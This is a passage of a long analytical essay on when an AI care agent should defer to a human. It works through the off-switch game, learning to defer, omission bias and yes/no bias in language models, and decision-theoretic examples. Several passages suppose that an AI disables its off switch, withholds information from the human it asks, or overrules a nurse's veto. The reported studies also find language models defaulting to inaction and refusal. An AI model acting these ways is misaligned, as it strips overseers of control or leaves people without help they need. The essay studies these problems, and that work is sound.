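So the robot never expects to lose by waiting, and it expects to gain if *U* could be either positive or negative. The expected gain is the smaller of the expected harm that her veto prevents and the expected benefit that her permission secures. If the nurse is always right and asking her has no drawbacks, these are 6(1 - *p*) and 10*p*. At *p* = 0.5 they are 3 and 5, so the agent expects to gain 3 by asking, because asking is worth 5 and moving the woman without asking is worth 2.

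The gain depends on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose *U* is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is then worth

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve and φ is its height. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, waiting is worth about 1.40 and acting is worth 1, a gain of 0.40.

| Standard deviation of *U* (mean 1) | Gain from waiting |
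|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 |

As the robot becomes certain that the act is good, the human would almost never veto it, and the gain from deferring approaches zero. Raising the mean also shrinks the gain, which is only 0.06 with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

The robot gains by waiting because the human's veto depends on *U*. If lightning triggered the switch at random instead, waiting would never be better than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

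On this argument, the robot waits because the human knows something, not because she has a right to decide, so another source of the same information would do as well. If a blood test could settle whether to move the woman and subtracted only 0.5, the agent would order the test instead of calling a nurse, which subtracts 1. The paper acknowledges that the human is the only source of information in its game, and that with other sources the robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

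### The price of asking and the risk of error

With the penalty of 1 for asking restored, asking a perfect nurse is worth 10*p* - 1. Asking is the best option when *p* is between 0.1 and 5/6, and above 5/6 the agent moves the woman without asking. At *p* = 0.9, moving her is worth 8.4 and asking is worth 8, so the agent sends her to the respite home without calling a nurse who would certainly have caught a mistake. Among 100 such residents, about ten would be worse off for the move, losing 60 in total, but the penalties for asking about all 100 would have come to 100. The agent's reasoning is sound if the penalty is set correctly, though the families of those ten may still think that somebody should have called.

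Now suppose the nurse gives the right answer with probability *r*, whichever answer that is. Asking her is worth

10*pr* - 6(1 - *p*)(1 - *r*) - 1

and at *p* = 0.5 this comes to 8*r* - 4. It is better than leaving the woman when *r* is above 0.5 and better than moving her when *r* is above 0.75. A nurse who is right 70 per cent of the time clearly knows something, but asking her is worth 1.6 and moving the woman straight away is worth 2. The less reliable the nurse, the narrower the range of *p* in which the agent should ask.

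| How often the nurse is right | Ask only when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 and 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.17 and 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.24 and 0.56 |
| 70% | 0.32 and 0.44 |
| Less than about 63% | never |

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about *U* and let the human's reliability differ between good acts and bad ones. The robot then needs only five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how often the human is right in each case. Deferring is worth

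*P*(good) × *r*(good) × average benefit - *P*(bad) × [1 - *r*(bad)] × average harm

before any price for asking. (The theorem as printed has *r*(bad) in the second term, but the proof has the correct version.) Consider two nurses who are each right 75 per cent of the time when *p* is 0.5. One is wary of moves: she is right 95 per cent of the time when the woman should stay and 55 per cent of the time when she should go. The other has the opposite habit. Asking the first is worth 1.6 and asking the second is worth 2.4, so only the second is worth calling, because a missed move costs 10 and a needless one costs 6.

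In this model, the human has only two options, so every mistake is a choice of the worse one. Later writers have called it unrealistic that she errs as if she wanted to minimise her own utility, but this objection doesn't affect the calculations. However, the model can't predict when people will err.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect human who allows an act worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(-*U*/β)), where a larger β means more noise in her choices. If β is 2, she allows an act worth -6 about 5 per cent of the time and an act worth -1 about 38 per cent of the time, so most of her mistakes are over small stakes. If *U* is normally distributed, the robot's gain from waiting is one term minus another. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her choice responds to *U*. The second is what the robot would lose if her corrections came at random. In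 the earlier example, with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and a perfectly rational human, the terms are about 0.70 and 0.31.

If the second term is larger, the robot should act without asking. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the right course is clear and the passenger cannot judge it. Few people would want that car to give the child an off switch. But a machine that may bypass incompetent humans has to judge who is incompetent, and it can be wrong. If the agent believes the nurse is right 70 per cent of the time and the true figure is 95, then at *p* = 0.5 it moves the woman without asking, for a value of 2, when asking the nurse would have yielded 3.6.

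### When the agent's own estimate is wrong

Whether the agent asks also depends on its own estimate of *p*, so an error that makes it too confident can keep it from asking when it most needs the answer. Suppose the care company lost touch with its sickest residents, and the agent estimates *p* = 0.9 from the company's records when the true figure is 0.6. The agent calculates that it gains 0.4 by not calling a nurse who is always right. At the true figure, moving the woman without asking is worth 3.6, and asking first is worth 5.

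An agent that starts out certain can't learn from correction either. If it assigns zero probability to the move being harmful, it must conclude that the nurse is wrong to object.

A designer might try to fix this by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

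Underconfidence can do less harm than overconfidence. If the agent's estimate is 0.6 and the truth is 0.9, it calls the perfect nurse unnecessarily and loses 0.4, compared with the 1.4 it lost through overconfidence. When the nurse is reliable and calling loses little, a designer who can't make the agent's estimates accurate should make them too low rather than too high.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

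In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. A real nurse may know the woman well but not have read the records the agent has read. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant may then do better by sometimes acting without permission, even if the human is perfectly rational and has exactly the same goals as the assistant, and asking takes no time or effort.

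In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

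If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. Running the code is worth -1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The overall expected value is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the user can infer from the question that the code is modern, and the expected value rises to 1.75, the highest the pair can reach.

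If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, and if the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues prove that, between these extremes, the best assistant can defer less when the human is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks a user who can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking. The pair's expected value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user has less control. Giving the assistant less information can also lead it to ask less.

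Letting the two communicate solves the problem only if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed. She then knows at least as much as it does, so it can always defer. Slightly expanding a channel that remains limited can make matters worse. In some of the paper's games, allowing the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. The care agent should therefore send the nurse the records along with the question, since "move her tonight?" alone leaves out what the agent knows.

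Some people don't infer anything from being asked. Giving such a person more information can lower the expected value she and the assistant achieve together, because the assistant can no longer rely on her to respond in the way that best fits what it does. An assistant that chose what she saw could then have a reason to withhold information from her. This seems more serious than the lost value in the file example, because people rely on deferral to keep a check on the assistant.

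### Agents that don't maximise expected utility

The argument for waiting assumes that the AI agent maximises expected utility. The philosopher Sven Neth objects that it may not, and that it may then place no value on learning what the human wants.

This objection is weak if the human is infallible and asking involves no loss. Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives whatever *U* turns out to be, so any agent that discards dominated options can wait. The objection is stronger if asking involves a loss or the human makes mistakes. An agent following maximin, which already refused to give up 1 for a perfect answer, won't defer to a nurse who might wrongly tell it to move the woman, even if asking her involves no loss. A maximiser at *p* = 0.5 would defer to such a nurse if she was right more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

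*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* responds to the criticism that an agent may lack precise probabilities. It argues that ordinary Bayesian learning can recover incomplete human preferences. However, it acknowledges that an agent may not update by Bayes' rule, or may not update at all, when it receives information about those preferences, and it treats this as an open problem.

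### Why the agent has to represent its uncertainty

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns about a human before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. She sends the robot a set of her choices between pairs of options, and it estimates her utility function from them. She isn't fully rational and sometimes picks the worse of two options that are close in value. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot will defer to such a person only if it is uncertain about her utility.

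Suppose the agent is sure that moving the woman is worth 2, and the nurse would approve the move with probability 0.9. Deferring to her is then worth 1.8. From the agent's point of view, she can only agree or make a mistake, so it has no reason to ask.

An agent can't tell from an action's expected value alone how much it would gain by asking a human. At *p* = 0.5, moving the woman has an expected value of 2, the same as a move certain to be worth 2. If calling a nurse had no downside and her judgment were always right, calling her would add 3 in the first case and nothing in the second. Software that stores only the expected value therefore lacks the information it needs to decide whether to call her.

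The same three researchers tested this in their later paper on incomplete preferences, using 1,000 simulated games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. When it kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, deferring was never its best option. When it kept a probability distribution, it sometimes deferred, and rough approximations of the distribution led to much the same decisions as more exact ones. They also prove that if asking carries any penalty, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to an infallible human. They advise people who value their role as supervisors not to penalise the agent for contacting them. That is reasonable if the penalty is arbitrary, but if it represents a real burden, such as the use of the nurse's time, hiding it from the agent creates the kind of false value that Barrington warns against.

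An agent that decides for itself whether to ask a human will do so only if it is uncertain. A company could instead program its software to call the nurse before every move, however certain the software is.

### Making people choose between options they can't rank

The later paper also shows how a rational person can look unreliable to a machine. Suppose the woman's daughter cares about both comfort and familiarity, and the scores are the same as in the example of Wang's ensemble (8 for comfort and 2 for familiarity at the respite home, 3 and 8 at the flat). She can't rank the two places, but the form requires an answer, so she uses a slightly different weight for comfort each time she is asked. If that weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the flat about two times in three.

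A machine that assumes she has a single, fixed utility function will conclude that she picks the worse option a third of the time. If it needs its adviser to be right 75 per cent of the time, it will then stop asking her, although she has made no mistake. The apparent errors occur mostly when her values conflict. If the respite home scored higher on both comfort and familiarity, she would choose it every time.

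The remedy is to let the human answer that she can't rank the options, and to have the machine learn a separate utility function for each thing she cares about. The three researchers prove that, if the human is rational, no alternative is then better than deferring to her. This guarantee is weaker than the original one because deferring and acting may also be unranked, in which case the theory doesn't determine which the machine should do. The model also assumes that the human keeps the existing option unless she finds the new one better, so in practice she keeps it whenever she can't rank the two.

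### Making the answer binding

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits can't ignore the veto, but a care agent that phones a nurse can hear her say "leave" and book the ambulance anyway. Suppose the company requires the agent to ask a nurse who is right 80 per cent of the time, and the agent's own estimate is *p* = 0.9. Her "leave" lowers *p* to about 0.69. Moving the woman is still worth about 5.1, so a maximiser would overrule the nurse if it were free to treat her answer as advice.

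Designers could give the agent a bonus for obeying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* examines this idea for instructions to shut down. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying, and those gains add up over its tasks. A bonus of 20 outweighs one move worth 10 but not three. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but it would make every obedient plan infinitely valuable, so the agent couldn't tell useful plans from useless ones.

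The paper's solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent compares plans first by whether they obey the instruction and considers welfare only to break ties. No amount of welfare can then outweigh obedience. This violates the Archimedean axiom of expected utility theory, which rules out such infinite differences in value.

The approach suits clear instructions such as "shut down". It works less well for "do not kill", which raises the problem with risky acts that D'Alessandro described. "Leave her at home" seems clear enough, but a binding answer also prevents the agent from correcting the nurse. In the example above, the agent would expect to lose 5.1 each time it obeyed the nurse's "leave". Whether the company should accept that loss depends on how much it trusts the agent's estimate of 0.9. If it trusted the estimate fully, it wouldn't have required the call.

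### Learning to defer

The formulas above treat the nurse's accuracy as known. In practice it varies from case to case, and so does the machine's. Machine-learning researchers have developed a method, called learning to defer, that estimates both. The system is trained on past cases, each with the correct answer and the human expert's answer. It learns which cases to decide itself and which to send to the expert. In the simplest version, it defers when the expert is more likely than the machine to be right about that case.

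Chow's rule ignores the expert, and this can make a large difference. Suppose half the company's residents have heart failure and half have dementia.

| | Machine is right | Nurse is right |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 70% | 60% |
| Dementia | 85% | 97% |

A system that defers whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent passes the heart-failure cases to the nurse and keeps the dementia cases, and 72.5 per cent of the decisions are right. That is worse than either the machine alone (77.5 per cent) or the nurse alone (78.5 per cent). A system that compares the machine with the nurse does the reverse, and 83.5 per cent of the decisions are right.

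Comparing the care agent's accuracy with the nurse's leaves out how much harm each kind of error does. The agent would also have to count a missed move as a harm of 10 and a needless move as a harm of 6, and subtract a penalty for calling the nurse. It would need past cases with known right answers, but the company has few, because each resident spends the night in only one place and nobody sees how they would have fared in the other. The nurse's record may also be a poor predictor of how well she does once the agent sends her only the cases that are difficult for it.

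Lin and colleagues point out that when an agent works in many steps, each step builds on its earlier output, so its errors are correlated. The agent's confidence can be accurate at every step and still be a poor predictor of whether the whole task will succeed. An agent that asks for help only when a single step looks doubtful may therefore never ask, even as the task goes wrong.

### Asking when mistakes are irreparable

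Most learning algorithms try every kind of action to see what works, which is unacceptable if one mistake could do permanent harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask when an agent can learn safely from a mentor instead. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error.

In their model, the agent faces a series of *T* cases. In each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that case, and the product of these probabilities across all cases is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. For a good agent, both the regret and the share of cases in which it asks would approach zero as *T*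 grows.

The model assumes that experience carries over between similar cases. If the mentor's action was right for one resident, the possible loss from taking it for another is at most proportional to the difference between them. Even so, the first theorem shows that in the worst case, an agent's regret approaches 1 if the share of cases in which it asks the mentor falls to zero. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

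The proof divides the possible cases into many narrow sections, each with its own right action. The agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. Suppose there are a million cases and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

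Plaut and colleagues then show that questions can become rare if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. To keep mistakes infrequent, their agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and reduces the weight of policies that would have answered differently. To make each mistake less dangerous, it also asks whenever the current case is too unlike every earlier case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. If it plans to leave the woman at home, it looks for a similar resident whom the nurse told it to leave at home, and calls the nurse if it can't find one.

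This agent doesn't need *p*, a prior over the woman's welfare, or a penalty for asking, so a badly chosen prior can't stop it from calling the nurse. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it relies on a mentor less and less, but it measures how similar two cases are, whereas theirs considers a set of world-models.

The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If *n* numbers describe each case, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100,000 questions in a million cases when *n* is 1, and about 720,000 when *n* is 10. Describing a frail person would surely take more than ten numbers. These are upper limits, and an agent might need far fewer questions in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

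The proof also compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of cases, so it doesn't count the ways the agent's actions make later cases harder. A night in the respite home that leaves the woman confused will affect every later decision about her. The researchers leave open whether an agent can learn to act well in such settings while asking the mentor less and less often.

The agent also can't be expected to do better than its mentor, so matching her offers little protection if she often makes irreparable mistakes. For high-stakes uses, the paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better not to use AI at all where no such person exists.

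## Is doing nothing a neutral choice?

Suppose an agent can't rank moving the woman against leaving her at home. It has a reason to leave her there only if moving her needs a justification that leaving her doesn't. Philosophers discuss this as the difference between doing and allowing harm. The agent does harm if it moves her and the strange room confuses her, and it allows harm if it leaves her at home and she gets cold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists think that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree.

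### Doing harm and allowing harm

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide passes someone else who needs help. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over a person trapped on the road. Either way one person dies and five live, but most people accept the first and reject the second. Foot explains this by arguing that our claim not to be interfered with is stronger than our claim to be helped.

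James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He compared two cases. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the second, Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones stands by while he drowns. Jones seems no better than Smith, even though he only let the boy die.

Shelly Kagan also denies that the difference matters morally, but he objects to Rachels's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan thinks such arguments assume that each feature of an act adds a fixed amount to how good or bad it is. If one pair of cases can prove that killing is no worse than letting die, another pair, such as Foot's, can prove that it is worse, so the method leads to a contradiction. Kagan objects to the distinction itself because its defenders haven't described it in a way that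 both sorts the cases correctly and explains why it should matter.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm on the basis of rights. If others could use people's bodies whenever it did enough good, people would have little say over their own lives. Quinn also thinks Rachels's example misses the point, because the distinction concerns how hard a harm is to justify. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so both are plainly in the wrong, and the difference appears only when there is some reason to choose the harmful course.

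That reply seems right, and there are good reasons to move the frail woman. But at *p* = 0.5, the agent that counted losses double left her at home, as would any agent that weighted losses more than about 1.67 times as heavily as gains. So an agent following even a modest version of Quinn's view would leave her at home, while a maximiser would move her.

### When designers choose the default

Suppose two companies use AI agents to care for women in identical circumstances. At the first company, a woman stays at home unless the agent books her a move to a respite home. At the second, the software books that move every evening for anyone who looks unwell, and the agent can cancel it. If the agent does nothing, an unwell woman stays at home at the first company and is moved at the second. If only the agent's own conduct matters, then when a move harms her, the first company's agent has done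 harm and the second's has merely allowed it. A company could then make its software's harms easier to justify by changing a setting.

Jonathan Bennett's account of the distinction has the same difficulty. He asks, roughly, whether most of the ways an agent could have behaved would have led to the harm. Only one of the first agent's possible commands, "book", moves the woman, and only one of the second's, "cancel", keeps her at home. It is hard to see why the number of commands should matter morally, and Bennett concluded that it doesn't.

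Foot's account handles this case better. She distinguishes starting a harmful sequence of events, or keeping it going, from merely letting an existing one continue. The automatic booking starts a sequence that ends with an ambulance arriving, so the company has done the harm even if the agent never acts. *Letting Climate Change* discusses a similar case and connects it with work by Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna. A poisoner puts a lethal dose in someone's teapot in the morning and could still warn the victim in the afternoon. Staying silent is an omission, but it is hard to say that the poisoner merely let the victim die.

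Only the part of the distinction that protects the woman survives. If she has a right not to be taken from home without consent, taking her in an ambulance that nobody cancelled violates that right as much as taking her in one that the agent called. The company and its software should therefore share responsibility for the move, whatever the software does by default.

Another common defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm is that, if the two were equally bad, people would have to give up most of their time and money to help strangers. This does not excuse a care agent's inaction, because the agent has no life of its own to protect. It is also responsible for arranging the woman's evenings, so leaving her in a cold flat looks more like a nurse neglecting a patient than a stranger passing by.

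The default can also differ from what would have happened without the agent. Suppose a human coordinator used to visit each evening, and would have noticed the cold and moved the woman. The company then replaces the coordinator with the agent. If the agent does nothing, she is worse off than if the company had never installed it.

### Waiting for better information

A separate reason for leaving her at home tonight is that the agent may know more tomorrow. Suppose a move can't be undone, but the agent will know by morning whether she is better off moved. If it waits, it can move her only if she needs it. Let *d* be the welfare that a needed move loses through the delay. Waiting is then worth

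*p*(10 - *d*)

and moving her now is worth 16*p* - 6. At *p* = 0.5 these are 5 - 0.5*d* and 2, so waiting is better as long as *d* is less than 6. In general, waiting is better than moving her now when *d* is less than 6(1 - *p*)/*p*.

| Probability that she is better off moved | Move her now | Wait, if the delay loses 2 | Waiting is better than moving now if the delay loses less than |
|---|---|---|---|
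| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 0.7 |

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for wild land, which a developer can build on later but can't restore afterwards. Option value doesn't depend on any moral difference between doing and allowing, so someone who agrees with Rachels that there is none should also wait in such cases.

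Option value depends on how much of a mistake the agent could repair. If the woman could come home in the morning after a bad move, and so lose only 2 instead of 6, moving her tonight would be worth 4 at *p* = 0.5. Waiting would then be better only if the delay lost less than 2.

Whether waiting is better also depends on how reliable the morning's evidence is. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, and a needless move would still lose 6, waiting is better at *p* = 0.5 only if *d* is below 3.5.

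Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The cold might give the woman pneumonia, which moving her the next day wouldn't cure. If the pneumonia wiped out 8 of the 10 that a timely move would have gained, waiting would be worth only 1 at *p* = 0.5, and the agent should move her tonight.

The respite home might also give the bed to someone else. If the delay loses 2 and the bed has a probability *q* of still being free in the morning, waiting is worth 4*q* at *p* = 0.5, so the agent should wait only if the bed is more likely than not to remain free. If the home will hold the bed overnight, and arranging this subtracts 0.5, the agent should reserve it, for an expected value of 3.5. The agent has to act to keep both choices open, because doing nothing could lose the bed.

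### Omission bias in people and language models

Psychologists use "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Quinn would say this judgment is often correct. Here the term means only a preference for inaction that persists when the framing is reversed, so that inaction brings the opposite result. Someone with this bias wouldn't book the woman's move, and wouldn't cancel it if it were already booked.

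*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested people and four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) for omission bias. The first study used 22 realistic problems and a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so a general respect for moral rules doesn't explain the result.

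404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant doing nothing.

A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas. It found the omission bias again, and most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A third, with 491 people, used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When asked both about doing something and about not doing it, people showed an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the models showed average gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points.

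The biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the version without this training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the explanation is plausible because people who rate a chatbot's answers one at a time would not notice that it gives the same answer to opposite questions.

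The four models were current when Cheung and colleagues began this work, but all are now more than two years old.

### Reversing the default in 218 scenarios

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 680 ambiguous moral scenarios in an existing collection. They used a language model to write two versions of each scenario, with the same two possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one scenario, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the driver must decide whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the driver must decide whether to stop the friend.

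Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues classify this as omission bias, and answering "yes" to both as action bias. Someone who answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other favours the same outcome for the deer in both versions.

To find difficult cases, researchers had a language model respond to each scenario as a follower of each of five moral theories: utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. They kept a scenario only if at least one theory consistently favoured one outcome and at least one consistently favoured the other. They then gave the remaining 218 scenarios to eight models.

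| Model (with number of parameters, where known) | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 11% | 5% | 84% |
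| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model answering at random would favour the same outcome half the time, so the top two models in the table were less consistent than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but the most action bias. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias, though Lee and colleagues don't claim that this holds in general.

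Of the eight models, only the two Qwen3.5 models were recent when Lee and colleagues ran their tests in 2026. The other six date from 2024 or early 2025. Five further models showed the bias, at rates from 6 per cent for GPT-4o, another old model, to 25 per cent for GLM-4.6. The rate was 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 per cent for Grok 4.3.

These rates would be lower in a less selective set of scenarios. The eight models chose inaction in both versions an average of 30 per cent of the time in the selected scenarios, but about 17 per cent of the time in a random sample of all 657 usable pairs.

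Answering "no" to both questions isn't always a mistake either. An agent that keeps the default unless another option is better at every probability in its range could answer that way, and moral theories disagree about these scenarios. Some people would also think it wrong both to order the killing and to override the friend. But the instructions forbade the models to abstain or hedge, so this exercise differs from tests of explicit abstention. The "yes" or "no" answers alone also can't show whether a model has a considered policy of leaving things alone or only a habit of doing so.

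Either way, the default determined the outcome. If Gemma 3 12B declined to act in one version of a scenario, there was at least a 55 per cent chance that it also declined in the other. So when such a model leaves the frail woman at home, it may not have judged that she is better off there, since it might well let her go if the ambulance were already booked.

### Inaction or the word "no"

In both versions of every OMIT scenario, "no" is the answer that leaves the default in place. A model biased towards the word "no" would therefore appear biased towards inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models may have this bias. When its English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of neutral labels, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. However, the models it tested are from an earlier generation.

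Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked whether the model approved of or opposed a course of action, changed the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This distinguishes between a preference for a word, a preference for a position on the page, and a preference for endorsing whatever the question proposes.

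On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the answer printed last. It had no detectable preference for endorsing or rejecting proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning set to its lowest level, had almost no bias towards either word but had a bias of 0.42 towards endorsing the proposal, even when the answers had neutral labels. Such a model might agree that the woman should move and, asked separately, agree that she should stay.

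The 18 per cent omission bias that Lee and colleagues found in Sonnet 4.5 could therefore be partly or wholly a preference for "no". Huang's figures can't be used to estimate how much of it is, because a preference for "no" as strong as the one Huang found would have produced a bias far above 18 per cent, and asking whether a model approves of an act differs from asking whether it will perform one. Lee and colleagues could find out by adding questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

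Designers can avoid part of the problem by letting models state their decisions in their own words instead of answering "yes" or "no". When Huang did this, 97.5 per cent of 23,035 responses committed to a course of action, according to two separate language models that read them. The decisions also agreed well with ratings the tested models had given on numerical scales. Open answers remove the bias towards particular words, but a model could still prefer whatever happens by default.

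That default may have more than one cause. *CogBias* (2026) notes that psychologists distinguish omission bias from status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs. OMIT only partly separates the two. A model biased toward keeping the deer alive, as it is now, will stop the friend in the second version, and so counts as consistent. A model biased toward letting existing plans go ahead will answer "no" twice, just like one biased against acting.

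### Prompts that reduce inaction can increase action

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt. In the first, they asked the model to think step by step before answering. In the second, they asked it to state a general moral principle and then apply it. In the third, they asked for a tentative answer, the best case against it and a final answer. In the fourth, they asked the model to give a tentative answer and then imagine the same situation with the default reversed.

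| Prompt | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the default reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

These figures are averages over the eight models. Thinking step by step reduced omission bias in all eight but more than doubled the average rate of action bias. Gemma 3 12B went from choosing inaction in both versions 55 per cent of the time to 10 per cent, and from choosing action in both 1 per cent of the time to 23 per cent. Across all the models, Lee and colleagues followed 517 pairs of answers that had been "no" twice. With step-by-step thinking, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 became "yes" twice, so roughly a fifth of the pairs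 that changed moved to the opposite bias.

Stating a principle first was less dependable. It reduced omission bias in six of the models but raised it from 49 to 90 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model does better when it settles on a moral basis before answering, and that a model which has already answered "no" tends to justify that answer afterwards. Consistent with this, both prompts that asked for a tentative answer made results worse on average. But the reasoning supports the idea only weakly, since moral principles appeared in about 61 per cent of the pairs that became consistent and about 62 per cent of those that switched to action in both versions.

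Asking a model to imagine the reversed default is therefore a poor way to correct it. The care company could instead ask the model in one call whether to book the move, and in a separate call whether to cancel a move already booked. If both answers are "no", the company has learned nothing about whether the woman is better off at home, and should decide on other grounds or ask the nurse.

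## Do the humans who are asked decide better?

Advice to "ask a human" is incomplete until someone specifies which human. Instead of the duty nurse, the agent could call the care company's manager, the woman's daughter or, on a night when she is well enough to talk, the woman herself. The nurse knows the most medicine, the daughter knows how her mother has coped with strange rooms before, and the manager knows which beds are free. Their interests also differ, since the daughter may be hoping for a night's sleep and the manager loses money on an empty bed.

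### What makes a person worth asking

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the value of handing over a decision depends on how accurate the other party's beliefs are, how closely its values match one's own, and its reach (the options open to it). They write about people delegating to AI systems, but the same considerations apply when an AI system hands a decision to a person.

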